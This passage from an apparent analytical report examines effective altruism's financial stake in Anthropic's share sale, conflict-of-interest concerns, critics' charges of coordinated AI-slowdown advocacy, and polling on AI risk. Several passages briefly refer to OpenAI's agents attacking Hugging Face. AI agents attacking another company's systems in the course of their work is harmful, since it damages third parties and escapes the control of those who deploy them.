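| **Total for EA causes** | **$4.7 billion** | **$134 billion** | Calculated |
| **Per year** | **$0.47 billion** | **$13.4 billion** | Calculated; spending over ten years is assumed |

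Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, an average of a little over $600 million a year, though it has been growing and has probably given more than that in recent years. The low case would add about three-quarters of that average, and the high case would be more than twenty times as large. If the shares sold for $83, the founders carried out half their pledge and a quarter of all the gifts went to EA causes, the total would be about $31 billion, or $3.1 billion a year. Those three figures are also assumptions.

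The range is too wide to budget around, but even the low end would matter to a movement that has had one dominant funder. The money would also take years to arrive. Including the company's match, the founders and employees have pledged more than twice as many shares as Anthropic sold in its record offering, and selling them all quickly would lower the price.

Until someone sells the promised shares, their value depends on how investors value Anthropic. Under the high case's assumptions about giving, a one-dollar fall in the share price would cost EA causes about $1.1 billion, more than Coefficient Giving gives in an average year.

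### What counts as a conflict of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when other people rely on their judgment and they have a separate interest that could sway it. For example, a health inspector has one when she inspects her brother's restaurant. She may pass the kitchen because it is clean, but diners can't see it for themselves, so they have less reason to trust her than an inspector with no tie to the owner. The conflict is a reason to doubt her judgment, but it doesn't show that she is wrong.

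By this definition, an AI policy group has a conflict if it advises the public about Anthropic and hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff. A malaria charity that takes the same money has much less of one, because nobody relies on it for advice about AI. Effective altruists have worried about this on their own forum. A conflicted group might treat Anthropic leniently, treat OpenAI especially harshly, or prefer policies that suit Anthropic, and its staff might hesitate to criticise people who could pay their salaries.

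A financial stake can sway even honest people. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader thought that if equity could sway a man's judgment, he was probably the wrong person for the job. Another replied that it will rarely be obvious that human survival depends on a particular decision, and that in such unclear cases "even honorable humans tend to be vulnerable to rationalization". The second reader is more convincing, because few people would knowingly trade human survival for a donation, but many might find reasons to think that survival wasn't at stake.

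### Three critics

Williams published his essay on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies to stop the industry, and that "humanists" should lead instead. The movement's ties to these companies are easy to show, but it is harder to show that they prevent it from acting. People sometimes oppose companies they know well, and some of Anthropic's most persistent critics come from effective altruism.

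The forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes how donations from Anthropic's employees could favor some groups over others. (Moloch, the name of an ancient god, is internet shorthand for a bad outcome that a system produces although no one in it wants it.) Groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic carrying on, such as those that design tests for its models, are well placed to receive this money, while PauseAI and others whose work implies that Anthropic should slow down or stop are unlikely to get much. The post attributes this to how institutions work and doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith.

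Suppose, with invented numbers, that five groups want pacing and five want a full stop, and each has $10 million a year. If new donors give $100 million to the first five and nothing to the others, the pacing groups' share of the money rises from half to three-quarters. They can then hire more researchers and publish more reports, and a politician who asks what experts think will hear from them more often, even though nobody has changed their mind or lied.

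Émile Torres, a philosopher and former supporter of the movement, objects to effective altruism having this money at all. In September, Torres (2026) called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* and warned that the share sale would bring the movement billions. Torres's main evidence is how the movement behaved the last time it was rich. William MacAskill encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried to "earn to give", or take a highly paid job to donate more. Torres accuses MacAskill and others of repeating a story that Bankman-Fried lived modestly when he had a $35 million penthouse. The charity Effective Ventures bought an English country house, which Torres calls a castle, for $18.5 million.

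Torres exaggerates how close Anthropic is to the movement, and an expensive house tells us little about AI policy. The FTX comparison is more useful, because a movement that depended on one donor had a reason not to scrutinize him, and it didn't find the fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Anthropic's employees could give them thousands of new donors, but those donors all hold the same stock. If it collapsed, most of them would have less to give at the same time, just as FTX's beneficiaries all lost their funding together.

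Kathleen Stock, also a philosopher, is more interested in how donors deceive themselves. She writes that utilitarians can often persuade themselves that "self-serving actions are for the general good", especially when the good is supposed to come from money. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) retells a former employee's story of his job interview at Anthropic. The interviewer asked whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity, and he couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer. He said yes, but resigned before he received any shares.

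Stock mostly has mansions and private jets in mind, but her argument applies at least as well to the speed of AI development. An employee who has promised most of her shares to charity can tell herself that every month of growth pays for more malaria nets, and that slowing down would deprive children of nets they need.

### The replies

Effective altruists can answer that their funders also fund Anthropic's critics. Open Philanthropy gave about $7.7 million in 2020 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. In 2022 it gave more than $5 million to the Center for AI Safety, which later helped organise the statement accusing Anthropic of racing. These grants show that Open Philanthropy was willing to support people who disagreed with the labs, but it made the first before Anthropic existed and both before Anthropic's shares were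 worth much. Jaan Tallinn is a better example because he led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and two years later the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, asked every lab to pause.

Another reply is that pledged money isn't personal gain. This is true if the donor gives it away, and it answers the suspicion that effective altruists want to get rich from Anthropic. It is a weaker answer to the conflict of interest, because people can care as much about a cause as about their own wealth. The head of a charity, for example, wants it to grow. A donor who believes that $5,000 saves a life, the hypothetical figure used earlier, will see the loss of a billion dollars in donations as 200,000 deaths, and that may weigh on her more than losing money she would have spent on herself.

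The movement's own arithmetic provides a better defence. Suppose a full stop halved Anthropic's share price from $83. The shares pledged by founders and employees, together with the company's match, would lose about $89 billion in value. Charities that save a life for $5,000 could not spend nearly that much at that price, but even if they could, the loss would mean about 18 million fewer lives saved. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.22 percentage points would save as many people now alive. An effective altruist who thought a stop would lower the risk by even one percentage point should therefore support it despite the lost donations.

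So the money shouldn't decide the matter for anyone who calculates honestly. But the calculation requires an estimate of how much a stop would reduce the risk, and nobody can measure that. Someone who doesn't want the value of Anthropic's shares to fall can conclude that a stop is infeasible, or that it would help China, and then never have to weigh the donations. These reasons may be good ones, but an outsider who hears them from a group with a stake in Anthropic has to check them more carefully.

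Recusal and disclosure would help. Under a recusal rule, a grant officer with Anthropic shares would leave decisions about the company's critics to a colleague. Disclosure lets readers judge the conflict for themselves, and Open Philanthropy did this in 2017 when it listed Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI's staff. A charity could also sell donated shares as soon as it received them, so that its budget no longer depended on the share price, though it might still hope for more gifts.

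EA-linked funders don't seem to have adopted public rules of this kind for Anthropic. The clearest safeguard is Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer of their stake to a nonprofit, but it addresses only their personal profit. The nonprofit will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well, and because Moskovitz and Tuna haven't named it, groups that depend on it can't disclose that they do. Anthropic has a stricter standard for embedded evaluators, who should hold no shares in the lab they evaluate.

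### What the stake predicts

If the financial stake shapes the movement's views, we would expect its organisations to favour a slowdown over a full stop. A slowdown that bound every leading lab might leave Anthropic's lead, and much of its value, intact. A full stop would probably reduce that value far more, because investors are paying for models that Anthropic hasn't built yet.

Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism don't seem to have called for a full stop to AI development, which fits the idea that money has softened the movement's position. But funders and membership bodies seldom make such calls, and the preference for milder measures predates the money. Holden Karnofsky was already defending responsible scaling policies as a compromise in 2023, when Anthropic was worth a tiny fraction of its present value. He was also married to its president by then, so his case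 can't separate the effects of money, family and honest opinion.

Moskovitz fits the prediction only partly. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report from the day the shares began trading. The Times report describes Moskovitz, once a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board, as worried that both the company and AI are advancing too quickly for society to control. His philanthropy stood to gain billions, which gave him a strong reason to keep quiet that day. His worry is a reason to at least slow AI development, but it doesn't commit him to stopping it entirely.

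Other groups in or near the movement do not fit the prediction well. The AI Futures Project wants research to pause as soon as possible, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty that could last for decades. Nolan describes Anthropic losing allies in the safety movement just as its shares were making its staff rich. A split in late November 2026 would be surprising if the prospect of donations had bought the movement's loyalty.

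This evidence doesn't refute the selection argument, which predicts a change in which groups can afford to grow and doesn't depend on anyone changing their opinion. The argument can't be tested yet because most of the shares are still locked up. From spring 2027, observers will be able to see whether groups that want a full stop to AI development receive much of the new money, and whether groups that receive it become less critical of Anthropic. Donor-advised funds will make this harder to track, because they publish their grants but don't have to reveal which donor recommended each one.

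## The charge that effective altruists organised the call for a slowdown

Some critics think shares in Anthropic have made effective altruists too lenient with AI companies. The Trump administration instead accuses the movement of spreading fear to hold those companies back.

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, President Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Trump did not mention effective altruism in the remarks that Scribner reports, but a Pentagon post read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

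Forlini also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". His complaint fits Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons better than it fits the call for a slowdown.

These remarks were part of an organised effort. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described officials casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an attempt to make Amodei the face of "doomerism", a hostile word for the belief that AI may end in catastrophe. According to eNCA, a White House memo accused the effective altruism movement of preferring "shrimp over families". Some effective altruists fund kinder treatment of farmed shrimp, but that is unrelated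 to AI policy.

David Sacks had made the most detailed charge in November 2025, when he was still the White House's AI czar. He blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune (2025) describes as a supposed shadow network of effective altruist billionaires, bankrolled by people like Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried's exchange had collapsed three years before, so he can't have been paying for a campaign in 2025, though groups he had funded may still have been active. Sacks repeated the phrase in September 2026.

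Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown, and his officials argue that following the safety movement's worldview would let China overtake the United States. Forlini adds that the administration feared a slowdown would cause a sharp fall in the stock market, which AI shares had lifted.

The argument about China is serious, but it doesn't depend on the claim of a hoax or on who organised the campaign. If AI can't take over, there is little reason to slow down, whatever China does. If it can, the danger of losing the lead has to be weighed against the danger of building AI too fast, and an agreement with China becomes more valuable.

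### Three claims in one phrase

"Doomer Industrial Complex" combines three claims that need different evidence:

1. Money linked to effective altruism pays for much of the work on AI safety. Grant records could show this.
2. Groups linked to the movement coordinated the public campaign for a slowdown. Showing this would take messages, plans, contracts or payments, with dates earlier than the events they supposedly arranged.
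3. The worry about AI is therefore unfounded. Only evidence about AI could show this, such as a demonstration that companies can reliably control thousands of agents at once.

The claim about money is largely true, and the funding was already public knowledge. Coefficient Giving publishes its grants, and Jaan Tallinn has funded work on existential risk for many years. The movement's exact share of safety funding is harder to establish, because the labs also employ safety researchers and pay them out of their own revenue. Effective altruists also take some credit for the concern about AI risk. The genetics researcher Nadav Brandes told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that without the movement's "pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously today.

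Critics have long complained about the movement's influence in Washington too, but they used to draw a different conclusion from it. In 2023 Politico reported on a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers there. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) took this as evidence that the network served policies that favoured Silicon Valley. Some critics on the left still see the movement as the industry's friend. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that the Silicon Valley elite embraced it because it justified an oligarchy they wanted to build. Sacks thinks the movement is holding the industry back. A movement without a leader could contain some people who help the industry and others who hold it back, but it's hard to see how one plan could include both.

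### The Stanford Review's investigation

The most detailed case that the calls were coordinated appeared in a conservative student newspaper at the end of October. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, in which people linked to effective altruism exploited the Hugging Face attack, the employees' July statement and a resignation from Anthropic. The table separates the records from Wang's conclusions.

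| Item | What the records show | What the investigation infers |
|---|---|---|
| Two bills in Congress | Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's campaign contributors and first among Obernolte's. | Anthropic's money had something to do with the bills |
| The July statement | Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave it "organizational support" | Effective altruists orchestrated it |
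| Page Hedley of Guidelight | He has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was a director at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025 | Guidelight belongs to the EA network |
| Steven Adler of Guidelight | He worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, and in April he gave to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds | Adler belongs to it as well |
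| Encode AI | Its disclosed supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away Tallinn's money | So does Encode |

Hedley's ties to effective altruism go back more than ten years. Wang adds that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, but the fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley became a director.

The evidence about Adler is much weaker. The Roots of Progress Institute exists to promote technological progress, so it is an unlikely place to train people who want to slow technology down. His donation shows that he and Anthropic support some of the same politics. His past work at OpenAI is a simpler explanation for his interest in how labs behave. He also criticised both OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses as ad hoc.

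The suggestion about the two bills is weak. Rankings of campaign contributors usually combine a company's political committee with donations from its employees, so they don't show that Anthropic's management chose to give the money. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of one he already had, which helps explain how he could introduce it so soon. It was also stricter than the bill Anthropic's lobbyists later drafted, which makes it less likely that the company was paying for favourable legislation.

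The investigation found that two nonprofits with links to effective altruism helped to organise the July statement, so the claim of coordination is partly true. But the organisers hadn't hidden this, since the quotation about "organizational support" comes from the statement's own acknowledgement. A statement by employees of rival companies needs somebody to run a website and check signatures. Doing that work doesn't show that the organisers gave the more than 1,200 signatories their opinions. The signatories also knew more about the models than the nonprofits did.

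The investigation also describes the statement as a call for the government to slow AI down. The signers asked for help building the tools to do so, which is much less than the slowdown the alleged plot was meant to achieve.

None of the items in the table is a plan, message or payment for a campaign. Support for the word "premeditated" would require evidence from before 21 July that people were preparing to use an incident of this kind. Advocates may well have had proposals ready, as most advocates do, but they didn't cause OpenAI's agents to attack another company. Encode also doesn't look like part of an operation on Anthropic's behalf, since it employs Nathan Calvin, who wrote the list of nine complaints against Anthropic in October.

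### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. He resigned and wrote on X on 8 September that neither company was acting responsibly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) quotes him accusing them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post reportedly reached more than 100 million people within a day.

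A week later, Ben Goertzel (2026) gave a different account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. Goertzel is an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence and thinks the movement's fears of it are wrong. According to Goertzel, Coxon had long believed in AI doom, took jobs at the labs, and then chose when to denounce them, with a network's support.

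The earliest evidence is that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two EA funds. In 2022 he received a $20,159 scholarship from a foundation run by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings. Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip", because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. He adds that 80,000 Hours has long advised people to join the labs and change them from within.

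The fellowship is weak evidence, since an institution's donors don't determine what its fellows believe. The scholarship is stronger evidence, if the report of it is right. The programme was for people interested in the long-term future, so Coxon probably had some sympathy with longtermism before he worked on large AI models. That is relevant to any account of him as an ordinary programmer who suddenly changed his mind.

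The rest of the charge is inference. Coxon spent three years making OpenAI's models more capable, which makes it unlikely that he was there to sabotage them, though he could have hoped to gain influence. Goertzel thinks Coxon "probably" timed the resignation for effect. The timing cost Coxon equity that would have vested two months later, and *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) confirms that he gave it up. He told Axios that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also accused Anthropic of recklessness two months before it sold shares to the public, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that effective altruists were protecting their stake in the company.

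Coxon denied having outside help, but Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, points to reporting that a public relations firm was involved. If the firm helped him prepare the post, his denial was false, and people should be more cautious about anything that only he witnessed. If the firm began work after he posted, when journalists were calling, the denial could be true of the post itself. It also matters who paid the firm, because hiring a publicist is evidence of organised publicity but does not by itself show that effective altruists organised it.

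Coxon has been open about his plans, telling *Time* that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project and explain to the public what the next few years might bring. His fears seem heartfelt even to Goertzel.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger has worked on AI safety for years, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he was admitting something embarrassing about his own employer. His reply supports Coxon's main claims about what people at the labs believe, but it doesn't show whether they are right about extinction.

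### What coordination would prove

Most political campaigns are coordinated, including the campaign against the safety movement. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums, backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump. They accused the "doomers" of impeding American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Microsoft also got 235 companies to support its letter on open models. If being organised discredits a cause, it discredits these campaigns too. It would be fairer to ask each side to disclose who pays for its campaigns, and questions about Coxon's publicist would still be legitimate.

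Many people who favour a slower pace have no known connection with effective altruism. Sam Altman would be an unlikely agent of the movement, since much of the technology industry blamed it for his dismissal in 2023. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wants to "pump the brakes" until the country has mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). People can pick up a movement's ideas without joining it or taking its money, but almost every successful idea spreads this way, and that does not amount to coordination.

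The source of an idea still matters when people can't check the idea for themselves. If a funder supports only researchers who already expect disaster, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Readers can correct for this by looking for evidence the funder didn't select. One example is the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed even though it was embarrassing, and which would have happened whoever paid for AI safety research. If effective altruists had written every article about the attack, readers would have good reason to distrust the articles, but they would still have to explain what the agents did.

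### How widespread the worry is

The most quoted poll, conducted for Politico, found that 63% of Americans see at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called this outcome "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it "moderate". So 37% chose one of the two stronger answers. A person might use "moderate" for a 1% chance or a 30% one.

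Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The firm is based in London and is separate from the similarly named American group that Anthropic funds. The sample is a good size, but some respondents may have been reacting to the news. Coxon's post had spread the week before, and Amodei had published his essay on 12 September.

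The worry crossed party lines. Seventy percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Trump's. Forty-eight percent of respondents said AI was "good enough" and developers should pause, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. The reported choices didn't include slowing down, an option that might have drawn people from both groups. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

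About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The public's main suspicion therefore seems closer to Karpf's complaint about Anthropic than to Sacks's complaint about effective altruists.

Other polls, with different questions, also found a lot of worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of September that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an October poll by AP-NORC, which also found bipartisan concern about jobs. People can want slower AI to protect their jobs even if they aren't worried about extinction.

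A campaign in September can't have created all of this worry. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, the day before Anthropic asked for the option to pause. In that poll, 27% already thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. The worry was therefore common before many voters considered it urgent. Years of earlier advocacy may have contributed to it, as may films, chatbots and news about jobs. Polls can't separate these causes, and a majority can be wrong about a technical risk.

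### The movement's answer and the effect of the attacks

Effective altruist organisations have mostly responded by explaining themselves. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP for its November report that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He saw the attention as a chance to be more open, because people were curious. He also cited attendance at the October conference in New York as a sign of recovery after FTX. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian nonprofit, said the movement was "values-based" and denied that it was a single bloc.

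Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, even if that means "sometimes the story doesn't get told". He also said that it had grown large enough to influence the world. The lack of a leader doesn't rule out coordination, since separate groups can plan a campaign together. A full list of who funded and organised the summer's advocacy would be a better answer to the charge.

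Forlini writes that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the administration began its attacks, citing the 63% figure. But one poll can't measure a change, and the interviews for this one began on 13 September, before the Pentagon's post. The later surveys show only that worry was still widespread after the attacks. Nobody seems to have tracked what Americans thought of effective altruism itself during the autumn, so the attacks may have damaged the movement's reputation without making anyone feel safer about AI.

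The administration shifted its position somewhat after the attacks. Before the end of September, it signed the accord on outside auditing with the leading companies, even though Trump had called the danger a hoax. In November, according to the Politico account that Jarvis (2026) discusses in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates" united against AI companies in the midterm elections. Jarvis agrees that the coalition formed but objects to Politico's calling it "doomers", a word he reserves for technologists who say their own products could end humanity. The Democrats' victory made a federal AI law more likely. Trump has so far avoided a compulsory slowdown, but no law required one before he called the danger a hoax.
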